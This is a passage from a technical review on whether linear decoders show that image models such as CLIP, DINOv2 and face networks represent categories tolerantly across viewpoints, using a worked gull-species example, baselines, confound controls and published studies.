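These networks therefore had some category information that shape didn't explain. However, the categories were broad, such as animals and tools, and the objects did not rotate. The design was meant to separate shape from category, but people's judgements of the two still had a correlation of 0.48 for Set A, so Zeman and colleagues had to correct for it statistically.

Such a design can include a test of transfer. Bracci and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues that matched hands with gloves and torsos with shirts. A decoder trained to distinguish the body part from the clothing in one pair could also do so in the other, which had a different shape. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency in Shaping Animal and Tool Selectivity* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) likewise crossed animals and tools with round and elongated shapes, kept GIST statistics comparable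 between the categories, and varied whether the pictures contained coarse or fine detail.

Two gull species share most of their shape, so a useful test separates species from size and plumage tone. With rendered birds, the researcher could give each species both a light and a dark plumage, train the decoder on light A against dark B, and test it on dark A against light B. A decoder that relies on tone will score below 50%. However, some of these birds don't exist in nature, and the model's training data may include nothing like them. With real birds, the researcher has to find enough naturally dark members of the lighter species, which may require examining far more than 20 birds.

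### Silhouettes and scrambled textures

To measure how much the outline alone can explain, the researcher fills each bird with uniform grey, passes the silhouettes through the model and repeats the analysis with the same birds held out. If a decoder trained and tested on silhouettes reaches 75% at new angles and the original decoder reached 78%, the outline could account for nearly all of the transfer. The researcher can also test the original decoder, which was trained on photographs, on the silhouettes to see whether its direction responds to the outline.

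Texture scrambles keep the local pattern of the plumage but destroy its arrangement. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* used synthetic images like these. People could still identify some categories better than chance from the simplest textures. They did better with coarse categories than with fine ones, and better in colour than in grey. A decoder could also identify coarse categories from activity in the participants' higher visual cortex. Texture may therefore be a weaker rival explanation for fine-grained categories than for coarse ones, though two gulls with different speckling could be an exception.

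Scrambled pictures produce category patterns in the brain even when nobody can recognise them. In a study by Coggan and colleagues that Bracci and colleagues review, people saw scrambled objects before the intact versions, so they could not guess what the scrambled ones showed. The brain patterns for the two versions were still correlated. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties in the Emergence of Category-Specific Patterns of Neural Response in the Human Brain* reports that patterns for scrambled objects emerged in a similar way to those for intact ones but did not last as long. Low-level properties could explain the beginning of the response, but probably not all of it.

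The main drawback of both controls is that the pictures are unusual. A network trained on photographs may process a grey silhouette very differently from the outlines in ordinary pictures, so a low score on silhouettes is weak evidence that outline was unimportant. A high score is more informative because it shows that the outline is sufficient.

### Baseline decoders

A baseline decoder sets the score that the model's decoder must exceed. The researcher replaces the model's activation vectors with simpler descriptions of the same images and keeps everything else the same, including the split, the choice of λ and the number of principal components.

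A linear decoder on raw pixels is a poor test for some low-level statistics. Average brightness is a weighted sum of pixels with equal weights, so the decoder could use it. But a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, and with only 224 training images the decoder may not learn those weights. It can't calculate contrast, which requires squaring the pixel values. 50% accuracy from a pixel decoder therefore doesn't rule out either statistic. It's best to add a baseline that receives measured values for brightness, contrast, average colour, outline area, length relative to width and a few bands of spatial frequency.

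Gabor filters or GIST give a stronger baseline because they describe edges directly. An early layer of a trained network can serve the same purpose. Singer and colleagues used the second pooling layer of VGG-16 to approximate low-level features when checking how much their photographs and drawings differed. Such a layer is trained on photographs, so it will usually be harder to beat than fixed filters.

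An untrained network has the same layers as the model under test but random weights. Its filters still respond to edges and colours, and its pooling gives some tolerance to shifts in position. If it scores as well as the trained model, training contributed nothing that the test can detect. The researcher should average over several random seeds, since one set of random weights may separate the gulls well by chance. Beating this baseline is only modest evidence for a high-level species feature, because training can also improve how a network represents colour and texture.

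With only 40 birds, small differences between the model and a baseline are weak evidence that the model does better. If the model scores 80% and the brightness baseline 77%, each score has a standard error of more than 6 points when birds are treated as the independent units. Bootstrapping the bird-by-bird differences is more precise than comparing the two scores separately, because both decoders classify the same birds.

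Results for individual birds can also show what the model's decoder relies on. In the opening example, brightness gives the wrong label for 23% of birds, or about 9 of the 40. The decoders below score differently on those misleading birds. The other feature separates the species by 1.5 standard deviations and varies independently of brightness.

| What the decoder uses | All birds | Birds that brightness mislabels |
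|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 77% | 0% |
| The other feature only | 77% | 77% |
| Both, weighted equally | 86% | 57% |

The brightness decoder and the other-feature decoder have the same overall accuracy, so we can't tell them apart by comparing averages. Nine birds give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish 0% from 77%.

### Regressing out nuisance variables

When the images can't be changed, the researcher can try to remove a statistic from the activations. For each unit, they fit a straight line that predicts its activation from brightness, subtract the prediction, and train the decoder on what remains. The partial correlation that Zeman and colleagues used to correct for Set A is a related method. This approach doesn't require new pictures or excluding any birds, but it can remove too much or too little.

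Regressing out brightness can remove a real species signal. Suppose a unit does not respond to brightness and averages 1 for species A and −1 for species B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. Because A is also the brighter species, a line relating the unit's response to brightness across all the birds has a slope of 0.48. Subtracting that line reduces the difference between the species from 2 to 1.28, and accuracy falls from 84% to 72%. Estimating the slope from differences between birds of the same species avoids this problem, since the slope here would then be zero.

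The method can also fail to remove the confound. Suppose a unit responds only to the brightness of the plumage, but the researcher measures the brightness of the whole picture. If half of the variation in this measurement within a species comes from irrelevant things such as the sky, the fitted slope will be half as steep as it should be. After the correction, a decoder can still use this unit to separate the species with 70% accuracy, even though the unit encodes only brightness. The correction also leaves some of the confound if the unit's response to brightness is curved, because it removes only the part that fits a straight line.

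Fitting the line to all 320 images before splitting them introduces another bias. The remaining activations then have no correlation with brightness across the whole set, so if they rise with brightness among the training birds, they must fall with it among the test birds. Because species A is brighter, the decoder learns a relationship that tends to be reversed in the test, and its score can drop below 50%. Fitting the line only to the training birds and applying it unchanged to the test birds prevents this.

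Regressing out many statistics at once makes the problem worse. With 256 training images and all 512 GIST values, the regression can usually predict every training activation exactly, which leaves no residual to decode. The researcher would have to reduce GIST to a few components first, but the discarded components may contain the confound.

It is often clearer to train one decoder on the measured statistics and another on the statistics plus the activations, then report how much more accurately the second classifies new birds at new angles. That improvement reflects information that the measured statistics lack. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from information shared by the statistics and a genuine species feature, and regression cannot attribute it to either one. Separating them requires images in which the two vary separately, which is why Bracci and colleagues recommend combining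 statistical models with stimulus design wherever possible.

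## What such tests have found in image models

Published studies cover parts of the gull test. Some hold out objects and others hold out angles, but many use categories as different as lamps and sofas. The best evidence on closely matched categories comes from studies of faces.

### How current models cope with new viewpoints

Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a linear decoder on each of nine models and tested the decoders on new objects from ABO and CO3D. To find unusual views, they measured how far a model's activation vector moved when the camera moved slightly. They called a view unstable if this distance was above the 97th percentile. They then clustered the unstable views into accidental ones, such as a painting seen edge-on, and ones that are probably uncommon in training data.

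The table gives the decoders' accuracy for four of the models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with text, DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained on labelled photographs.

| Model | ABO, stable | ABO, uncommon | ABO, accidental | CO3D, stable | CO3D, uncommon | CO3D, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
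| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |

Across all nine models, accuracy on ABO was 4 to 19 points lower for uncommon views than for stable ones, and 18 to 28 points lower for accidental views.

The method itself produces part of this gap. Each model's own activations determined which views counted as unstable, and a vector that moves quickly is more likely to end up far from other members of its category. Two models' sets of uncommon views also shared, on average, only 12% of their combined images. The rows of the table are therefore based on mostly different images, and SigLIP's small loss on CO3D doesn't prove that it would beat DINOv2 on the same views.

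The split also didn't test new angles. ABO has a picture of each object every 5 degrees, so the decoder had trained on other objects at practically every angle in the test. An entirely context-specific code can score 100% under those conditions. The results are good evidence that these models can classify household products from most sides, but the models could be using different features for each side.

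CLIP's activations may hold category information for accidental views in directions that don't match the category names. When CLIP chose among the names without a trained decoder, its first guess on ABO was right for 40.2% of stable views and 0.8% of accidental ones. The decoder trained on its activations reached 63.2% on accidental views. But if most accidental views show flat things such as paintings, the decoder could also do well just by guessing a flat category.

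*What DINO saw* (2026) comes closer to a joint hold-out, though only for rotation in the image plane. It used a linear decoder that labels each patch of a photograph as background or one of 20 broad categories, such as bird or bus. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over categories. DINOv2 scored 0.762 on new upright photographs. The researchers then turned each photograph by 90 degrees, passed it through the model, turned the grid of activations back and applied the same decoder. The score fell to 0.456. It was 0.476 when they flipped the photographs top to bottom. When they shifted the photographs instead, with whatever moved off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge, the score was 0.760.

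The decoder's score therefore barely changes with position, but falls by about 40% after a quarter turn. Two changes to how the model encodes patch positions made little difference, with scores of 0.436 and 0.445 after the turn. Since nobody trained a second decoder on the turned photographs, it's unclear whether the category information disappeared or moved to other directions in the model's representation.

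*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tested rotation in depth, which is closer to the gull question. It used photographs of 15 kinds of object, storing labelled patches from some ranges of viewing angle and using them to label patches from the held-out ranges. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, generalised best, and three other recent models (SigLIP2, TIPS and C-RADIOv2) did much worse. The categories were broad, though, and the score counts background as a sixteenth class, so it partly measures how well a model separates an object from its surroundings.

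### Why similarity between views can mislead

Some researchers measure, without a decoder, how similar a model's activation vectors are before and after an image is rotated. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) did this for photographs rotated in the image plane, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In every model tested, similarity fell as the angle grew. It fell most steeply in DINOv2 and stayed relatively high in SigLIP and in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

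This ranking is weak evidence of which model has the most tolerant category code. In the invariant code from the earlier two-unit table, species A moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) when it turns to face the camera. The cosine similarity of those vectors is only 0.45, although a species decoder transfers perfectly. In the context-specific code, A moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding a third unit that always has a value of 10 raises the similarity to 0.99, but a decoder trained on side-on birds still scores 50% on facing birds. The researcher would need to compare the similarity with the similarity between different species at the same angle, and a decoder would still be a more direct test.

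The CLIP and DINOv2 vectors were class tokens, while the Qwen2.5-VL vector was an average over all tokens, so some of the difference between models may come from the researchers' choice of vector.

Training on several views of the same scene may improve tolerance to changes in viewpoint. *DINOcular* (2026) introduces a model trained this way and tests whether activations can be used to match the same physical point in two pictures. Multi-view training helped most when the viewpoints were far apart. In cluttered indoor scenes, a small version of the model beat every comparison model, including a larger DINOv3.

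*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) makes a related argument about whole objects. Each trial has two images of one object and one of another, and the task is to find the odd one out. The DINOv2 baseline's answer is the image whose activation vector is least similar to the other two. Neither the matching test nor the odd-one-out test measures whether a category decoder would transfer to new members of the category. For example, matching a point on a gull's wing across two photographs of that gull doesn't require any feature that the rest of its species shares.

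### Rotation information in the middle layers

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, examined every layer of four families of vision transformer: CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and the older ViT, which learned from category labels. Their task comes from a 1971 psychology experiment in which people saw two pictures of unfamiliar block shapes and judged whether they showed one shape from two angles or a shape and its mirror image.

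The team generated 20,000 pairs for each of seven versions of the task, which used block shapes, rotated text or tabletop scenes of fruit. For each layer, they averaged the patch tokens and trained a small non-linear network to classify each pair as rotated or mirrored. Performance usually peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last ones. When the block shapes differed only in their rotation about a vertical axis, every model did better than chance at some layer. When the camera's height could also change freely, only the largest DINOv3 model had any success, around layer 18.

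Two kinds of code could solve this task. One keeps information about the object's pose, which the small network can use to determine whether a rotation connects the pictures. The other, an invariant code, gives a shape the same activation vector from every angle and gives its mirror image a different vector. Mason and colleagues argue for the first because the vectors for a block shape in a successful layer traced a smooth circle as the shape turned through 360 degrees. Ding describes a stricter check for such a circle, in which one linear map, shared across scenes, has to predict how the activations change with the cosine and sine of the viewing direction.

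The decline in later layers is also ambiguous, because a layer that treats mirror images alike will fail the task even if it tolerates rotation well. This probably happens here, since ViT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained partly on horizontally flipped pictures, which they learn to treat like the originals. The mental-rotation scores are therefore an unreliable guide to which layer represents gull species most invariantly.

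The splits were also weak for this purpose, because the team divided the data by pair without holding out any range of angles, and the fruit scenes all drew on the same 20 items. Mason and colleagues also found that ViT did worse than the models trained without category labels, and suggest that learning categories favours invariance over pose. But the models were trained on very different collections, from about 4 million labelled pictures for ViT to 1.7 billion for DINOv3, so the type of training may not be the reason.

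### Networks compared with the visual cortex

Earlier research asked whether networks become more tolerant with depth, as the human visual system does. *Understanding transformation tolerant visual object representations in the human brain* (2022) compared fMRI responses to everyday objects with eight convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It covered Euclidean changes, such as moving or resizing an object, and non-Euclidean ones, such as changing its spatial-frequency content. It used three measures of tolerance:

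1. Whether the objects that produce the strongest responses in a voxel stay in the same order after the change.
2. Whether the distances between objects' response patterns stay the same relative to one another.
3. Whether a linear decoder trained before the change works after it.

In the brain, the three measures mostly agreed and rose from lower to higher visual areas. The networks did not show this pattern, including one trained on pictures with altered textures to encourage it to use shape.

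*Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports a sharper contrast for 14 convolutional networks, in which invariance of the second kind fell from lower to higher layers. It attributes this to the networks grouping all pictures of an object under one label by brute force, without preserving the relationships between objects.

This may sound incompatible with the networks' good performance, but the relationships between objects can change without harming a decoder. Suppose a layer has one unit that gives three gull species these invented values:

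| Species | Side-on | Facing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 2 |

A decoder trained on side-on views to separate A from the other two could use a threshold of 1 and still classify every facing bird correctly. Yet between side-on and facing views, the distance from A to B rises from 2 to 6, while the distance from A to C falls from 6 to 2. The distance from B to C stays at 4, so the correlation between the side-on and facing distances is −1. By the second measure, the code has no tolerance. A decoder trained on side-on views to separate B from C would misclassify every facing bird. Testing a single pair of species can therefore miss a change that would be obvious with three.

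In *Deep Orientation*, Conwell and Alvarez (2020) asked where, if anywhere, orientation invariance emerges in deep networks. Their benchmark was an fMRI experiment with 8 stimuli, each rotated by 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. In V3, an early visual area, turning a stimulus by 90 degrees changed the response as much as replacing it with a different stimulus. In the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects, responses to a stimulus did not differ significantly between any two rotations.

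Conwell and Alvarez describe the second result as strong invariance, but a difference too small to detect in a brain scan could still be large in the neurons, and voxels can make a context-specific code look invariant. With only 8 stimuli, the experiment also couldn't test whether the response to a category stays the same for new members. Its results provide a target for comparing networks with the brain, but a network that matched them could still fail the gull test.

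### How mirror symmetry arises

Many networks respond similarly to left and right profiles but not to the views between them. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2023), Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues traced this to a combination of training and pooling.

They rendered 25 exemplars in each of nine categories, with nine views per exemplar from left profile to right profile in steps of 22.5 degrees. For each layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they tabulated how different the activation vectors were for every pair of views. They then reversed the order of the views along one side of the table and correlated the result with the original. This correlation is high when mirror-image views produce similar activations but other views don't. It is near zero when all views produce similar activations, because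 the table then contains only noise.

For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. It stayed low for fruit and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry. The index did not jump in an untrained AlexNet. Replacing the fully connected layer with an average over positions produced nearly the same index, so the jump did not require the layer's learned weights.

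The explanation depends on equivariance. Let x be a picture, let g be the operation that mirrors a picture or a channel map, and let f be the convolutional part of the network. If f is equivariant to reflection, mirroring the picture simply mirrors the channel maps:

f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

Let h be an average over positions. Mirroring a map moves its values around without changing their average, so

h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

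The averaged vector is therefore the same for a picture and its mirror image. In the earlier wingtip example, for instance, one channel responded to the wingtip on whichever side it appeared.

A convolutional network doesn't have this property automatically. A filter that responds to a bill pointing right may not respond to one pointing left, so the network has to learn channels that respond to both. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested what makes it do so by training networks of one design in four ways:

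| Training set | Labels | Mirror symmetry for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs of ten symmetric categories, such as cars and birds | Category | High |
| House numbers | Ten digits | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them mirrored | Ten digits, with a mirrored 7 still labelled 7 | High |
| The same pictures, half of them mirrored | Twenty categories, with a mirrored 7 labelled separately | Low |

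The last two networks were trained on identical pictures, so the labels must have made the difference. This is strong evidence that a network learns to treat mirror images alike if its task rewards ignoring left and right, although there was only one network of each kind and a different random seed might change the size of the effect. None of the four training sets had faces as a category, so mirror symmetry can extend to categories that a network was not trained to label.

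Small local features were enough to produce the mirror symmetry. The team picked one strongly mirror-symmetric unit for each of the 225 objects and kept only the image patches that contributed most to its response. Shuffling those patches left the symmetry largely intact, so it did not depend on the object's overall arrangement. For a gull, the shape of the bill tip alone might be enough to produce it.

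### Yaw, pitch and roll

*View-symmetric representations of faces in human and artificial neural networks* (Zhu, Watson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether opposite head turns always produce similar activations or do so only when the two images mirror each other. The study used VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people, and showed it pictures of 15 other people. The pictures showed the head turned left and right (yaw) at 13 angles from −90 to 90 degrees, and up and down (pitch) at five angles from −30 to 30 degrees. The team produced roll by rotating front views in the image plane.

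They correlated the activation vectors for every pair of views, then fitted two models to the correlations. In the view-specific model, similarity falls steadily as the angle between the views grows. The view-symmetric model adds high similarity between views turned by the same angle in opposite directions.

For yaw, the view-specific model fitted the convolutional layers better, and the view-symmetric model fitted the fully connected layers better. Pitch produced no symmetry in any layer, as expected, because a face looking up isn't the mirror image of a face looking down. Roll produced symmetry from the convolutional layers onward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the early symmetry to faces turned 90 degrees either way, which lie horizontally and so share many edge orientations.

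Mirror symmetry also seemed to help the network identify people. In the fully connected layers, activations for two pictures of the same person were more similar than activations for pictures of two different people at every combination of yaw angles. The gap was largest when the views were the same or mirror images. When 69 people rated how similar pairs of faces looked, their ratings matched activations in the fully connected layers better than those in the convolutional layers.

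The main weakness is that VGG-Face was trained on horizontally flipped copies of its pictures, which would make it more likely to treat mirror images alike. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but note that symmetry for yaw has also appeared in networks trained without flips, including those of Farzmahdi and colleagues. The flips could still have made the effect larger.

### When mirror symmetry looks like invariance

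A left profile and a right profile are 180 degrees apart, the largest possible difference in yaw. In a mirror-symmetric layer, a decoder trained on gulls at 90 degrees can label new gulls correctly at 270 degrees but fail on smaller turns.

Take an invented layer with five units. One is active only at 0 degrees, one at 45 and 315, one at 90 and 270, one at 135 and 225, and one at 180. Whenever a unit is active, its value is 1 for species A and −1 for species B. The code is wholly context-specific except that it treats mirror-image views alike. Different tests, all on new birds, would give these scores:

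| Training angles | Test angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 270° | 100% |
| 90° | Any of the other six | 50% |
| Seven angles | The eighth, averaged over all eight choices | 87.5% |
| Six angles, without one mirror pair | Either view of that pair | 50% |

The 87.5% score depends on mirror-image views and could easily be mistaken for strong tolerance. Six of the eight angles have a mirror partner. When the researcher holds out only one of these six, its partner stays in the training set, and the decoder scores 100%. It scores 50% at 0 and 180 degrees, which have no partner. Holding out birds as well doesn't reveal this dependence, because the new birds still appear at angles whose mirror images the decoder has learned. Only the test in the last row, which removes both views of a pair from training, reveals it.

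The same issue affects the face study by Guntupalli and colleagues, because four of the five held-out head views had a mirror partner in training. A code that tolerates only mirror reversal could average 85% accuracy in that design, far above the study's peak of 41.2%, so mirror symmetry could in principle account for all of the transfer. Transfer to the front view would be the most informative result, because that view has no mirror partner.

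The same concern applies to current models, especially DINOv2 and DINOv3. They are trained to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copies, including horizontal flips, whereas CLIP's training usually alters images only by random cropping. Good transfer from left to right profile in DINOv3 is therefore expected from its training method, whether or not the model has any feature that also works on front views.

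### Faces as the closest fine-grained case

Recognising a person across views is the best-studied fine-grained problem. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (Parde and Castillo, 2016) found that a network could identify faces well and still keep accurate information about the face's yaw and pitch in its top layer.

Two years later, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) ran a more controlled test in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*. They rendered laser scans of 70 men and 70 women at yaw angles of 0, 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, each under two kinds of lighting. They passed these 1,400 images through the 101-layer face network described earlier and compared the top layer's activation vectors by cosine similarity. The AUC for telling whether two images showed the same person was about 1.

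Linear decoders could also read the yaw angle from the same vectors with an average error of 6.3 degrees, and they identified the lighting correctly for 95.2% of images. When the team plotted the vectors in two dimensions, the images of each person formed a cluster. Within each cluster, the images separated by lighting, and the views under each kind of lighting lay in order of angle. The layer's code for identity was therefore highly tolerant of changes in angle and lighting, although its activations were far from invariant to them.

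This design avoids the mirror problem because every head turned to the same side. But the largest turn was 60 degrees, well short of a full profile, and the AUC combined difficult pairs of views with easy ones only 10 degrees apart. As in the brain-scan study of faces, no identity had a second exemplar to hold out.

The team then made the faces harder to tell apart by morphing each one towards the average face. With at least 75% of a face's distinctive features left, the images still grouped mainly by person. At 50% or less, many grouped by viewing conditions instead, and each mixed cluster contained different people at one angle under one kind of light. Exaggerating the faces to 125% improved identification. The same network therefore tolerated changes in angle and lighting better when the categories were more distinct. A good result with two dissimilar gull species may not hold for two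 that birdwatchers often confuse.

Identical twins provide a natural version of this test. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022) compared people with a face network on pairs of photographs. One photograph showed a face from the front, and the other showed a face from the front, at 45 degrees or in full profile. Each pair showed one person, two identical twins, or two unrelated people of the same gender, race and approximate age. The researchers cropped every picture to the inner face, which removed hair and most of the head's outline. The network identified people more accurately than the human participants did. Pigmentation and skin texture could still help to match the photographs, even across a 90-degree turn.

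A network can rely on texture much more than people do. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, trained a 10-layer network to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces from 26 million images. The images showed the faces turned up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of 15. The network identified over 99.9% of the test images, but the team had split the images at random between training and test sets, so the network had already seen each person at each angle.

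They then altered two of the faces in ways the network hadn't trained on. Moderate changes to a face's 3D shape did not lower accuracy, while comparable changes to its surface texture lowered it by about 55%. When they distorted the shape so much that the faces looked grotesque, the network still gave the original name to 97% of the versions of one face and 94% of the versions of the other.

In the layer just before the output, responses to variations in shape depended on the viewing angle, but responses to variations in texture did not. A decoder could therefore transfer well between angles by using texture, even though the code for face shape was sensitive to angle. The test used only two faces and a small range of angles, so the result may not apply to other networks. It is still a good reason to run the silhouette and texture controls on a gull model before attributing transfer to the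 bird's structure.

### Species and car models

The available evidence on species and car models tests transfer less directly. For example, the single-viewpoint results of Yang and colleagues don't show whether a decoder trained on front views of cars would work on side views.

Tests on cars also need a pixel baseline more than tests on most other objects. Farzmahdi and colleagues found high mirror symmetry for cars and boats in every layer, and even in the raw pixels. A car's front and back have roughly similar outlines, so its left profile resembles its right profile. Transfer between the two sides of a car is therefore very weak evidence about the model.

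The bird studies by Klotz and colleagues and by Simon and colleagues used ordinary photographs without controlling the bird's angle, and did not test a species decoder at new yaw angles.

None of these studies combines closely matched categories, a joint hold-out and controls for low-level image statistics. Such a study may exist, though, because computer-vision researchers also publish similar tests as work on viewpoint robustness or on re-identifying vehicles and animals across cameras.

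## Whether the model uses what the decoder finds

Suppose a species decoder passes every test so far. It classifies new gulls at new angles, its decision variables barely change, and brightness and outline don't explain its score. The layer then contains a tolerant species feature, but the model may name the species without using it. In the extreme case of an untrained network, a decoder can often separate categories using the network's activations, even though the network's output weights are random and its answers are useless.

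### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a decoder can read some information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They use "representation" to mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A feature in an image model that carries information about species would not be a representation in this sense if no later layer responded to it.

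They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows:

1. Successful decoding shows that the pattern contains information about the stimulus.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
4. A linear decoder is a fair substitute for the brain's own way of reading its signals, because neurons plausibly combine their inputs in a similar way.

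If all four hold, the brain should be able to use whatever a linear decoder can read. Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. Neuroscientists already distrust non-linear decoders because they can extract information that the brain couldn't use. Linear decoders have a similar problem, because they use any difference between the conditions that raises their accuracy, whether or not the brain uses it.

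Most neurons in area V5 respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5. Decoders can also miss information that neurons carry. In the anterior face regions of the macaque brain, fMRI decoders could not identify individual faces, even though recordings from single neurons there showed a strong code for identity.

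Some of these errors come from the scanner and don't arise when every unit of a network can be read directly. But the decoder can still use any information that separates the categories, whether or not the network uses it. A unit in the next layer could in principle compute the same weighted sum as the decoder, but training has already set that unit's weights, and they may be quite different.

Decoded information is more likely to be used if it is linked to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged shapes while their brains were scanned. The shape's category could be decoded from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex. When people answered incorrectly, this information disappeared only in the lateral occipital cortex, which suggests that only that region's information guided their answers. But a region can also contain information that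 only correlates with what the brain uses.

They propose predicting behaviour by applying a psychological model to the activity patterns. For example, signal detection theory predicts that people will respond faster to stimuli far from a category boundary. In fMRI and MEG experiments, people did respond faster when a stimulus's activity pattern lay farther from the decoder's boundary. Another approach compares distances between activity patterns with people's judgements of how similar the stimuli are.

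This test is stricter than accuracy, but it is still correlational. Two gulls that look alike may have similar activation vectors in a layer and also confuse the model, even if the model's answer depends on something else. Ritchie and colleagues present these experiments as a way forward rather than sufficient proof of representation.

### Decoding for prediction and for interpretation

*Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) traces some of the confusion to the origins of the method. Engineers developed machine-learning classifiers to make accurate predictions, and neuroscientists adopted them to interpret brain function. When the goal is prediction, the source of the information matters only if it affects whether the decoder will work on new data. The source matters a great deal for interpretation, even though a score slightly above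 chance can be enough.

A 2006 competition shows the difference. Entrants used fMRI recordings to predict how people had rated segments of films. The winners were data scientists who said they had known little about the brain beforehand. Many of the voxels their classifier relied on were in the fluid-filled ventricles and other regions associated with physiological noise. The best predictions may therefore have come from head movements and bodily changes. The next year's competition had a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

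The brightness decoder described earlier would also work for a birdwatching app if species A were always brighter in the app's photographs, but its success wouldn't show that a model represents species.

### Rotation in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder (an image network like those discussed above) processes a picture, and a language model uses the encoder's output to answer questions about the picture. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* compared what a linear decoder could read from several encoders with what full vision-language models could do.

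The decoding test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The researchers rotated each character by 10 to 90 degrees in steps of 10, joined the encoder's vectors for the original and rotated pictures, and trained a linear decoder to choose among the nine angles. On scripts not used in its training, the decoder scored 78.3% with SigLIP, 83.1% with CLIP, 83.3% with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 93.3% with DINOv2, compared with 11.1% for chance.

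The full models had a different task, which was to say whether rotating one picture could produce a second. In half the pairs it could, and in the other half the second picture was a rotated version of a different character. Guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7% because it answered "no" to almost every pair, accepting only 2.0% of the matching ones. Idefics2, which uses a frozen SigLIP encoder, averaged 53.6% on six of the scripts and usually answered "yes". GPT-5.2 scored 75.6% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 76.9%. Nine people who tried 60 pairs from five scripts made no mistakes.

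The six main models still recognised rotated objects, correctly naming 94.5% to 100% of those shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from seven categories. GPT-5.2 also answered the rotation question correctly for 99.5% of photograph pairs. The models therefore struggled with comparing two pictures, especially of unfamiliar symbols, rather than with rotated pictures in general.

The gap between decoding and behaviour is real, but the two tests required different information. The decoder saw only true pairs and never had to reject a false one. It also could not have learned to do so reliably. Let x be the vector for the first picture and y the vector for the second. A linear decoder on the joined vectors computes

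d = p·x + q·y − t

For characters K and L and their rotated versions K′ and L′, the pairs (K, K′) and (L, L′) match, while (K, L′) and (L, K′) don't. The two matching pairs contain the same four vectors as the two non-matching pairs, so the decision variable d must have the same sum over both sets. No choice of weights can therefore make d positive for both matching pairs and negative for both non-matching ones. Decoding the angle well doesn't show that a match is as easy to decode from the encoder's output.

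The decoder may also have used traces that rotation left in the images. For every encoder, accuracy was highest at 90 degrees, at 99.1% or more, and that is the only one of the nine rotations that doesn't blur the picture. Training a decoder on simple edge statistics would show how much such traces matter.

Some failures also came from the wording of the question. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-32B choose between two full descriptions instead of "yes" and "no", its accuracy on printed English letters rose from 52.6% to 90.5%. On Omniglot, its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 65.3%, because the model accepted many more false pairs as well as many more true ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy changed by less than four points on either set.

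In the most informative experiment, the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was frozen and only the language part was trained, on 3,729 sketches with descriptions such as "a sketch of a dog". The training included no questions about rotation, but accuracy on the rotation question for other sketches rose from 56.4% to 90.8%, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to answer it. That information may not have been about angle. The false pairs showed two different images, and with seven categories, many of them probably showed different kinds of object. A model that had become better at naming sketches could reject those pairs because the two objects had different names.

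### Comparing the decoder with the output weights

In a network, the researcher can directly inspect how the model uses a layer's activations. Suppose the gull model computes each species' score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, x. If u_A and u_B are the weights for species A and B, the model scores A above B when (u_A − u_B)·x exceeds a threshold. The difference v = u_A − u_B is therefore the direction the model itself uses to distinguish the two species. For CLIP, the vectors for the two species' names serve as the output weights. DINOv2 has no category output, so the researcher would first have to choose a task for it.

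The check has four steps:

1. Calculate v from the model's weights.
2. At each yaw angle, subtract the mean activation vector of B from that of A. Call the result δ.
3. Calculate v·δ, which is the average gap that the model's own scores put between the species at that angle.
4. Calculate the cosine of the angle between v and the decoder's weights w.

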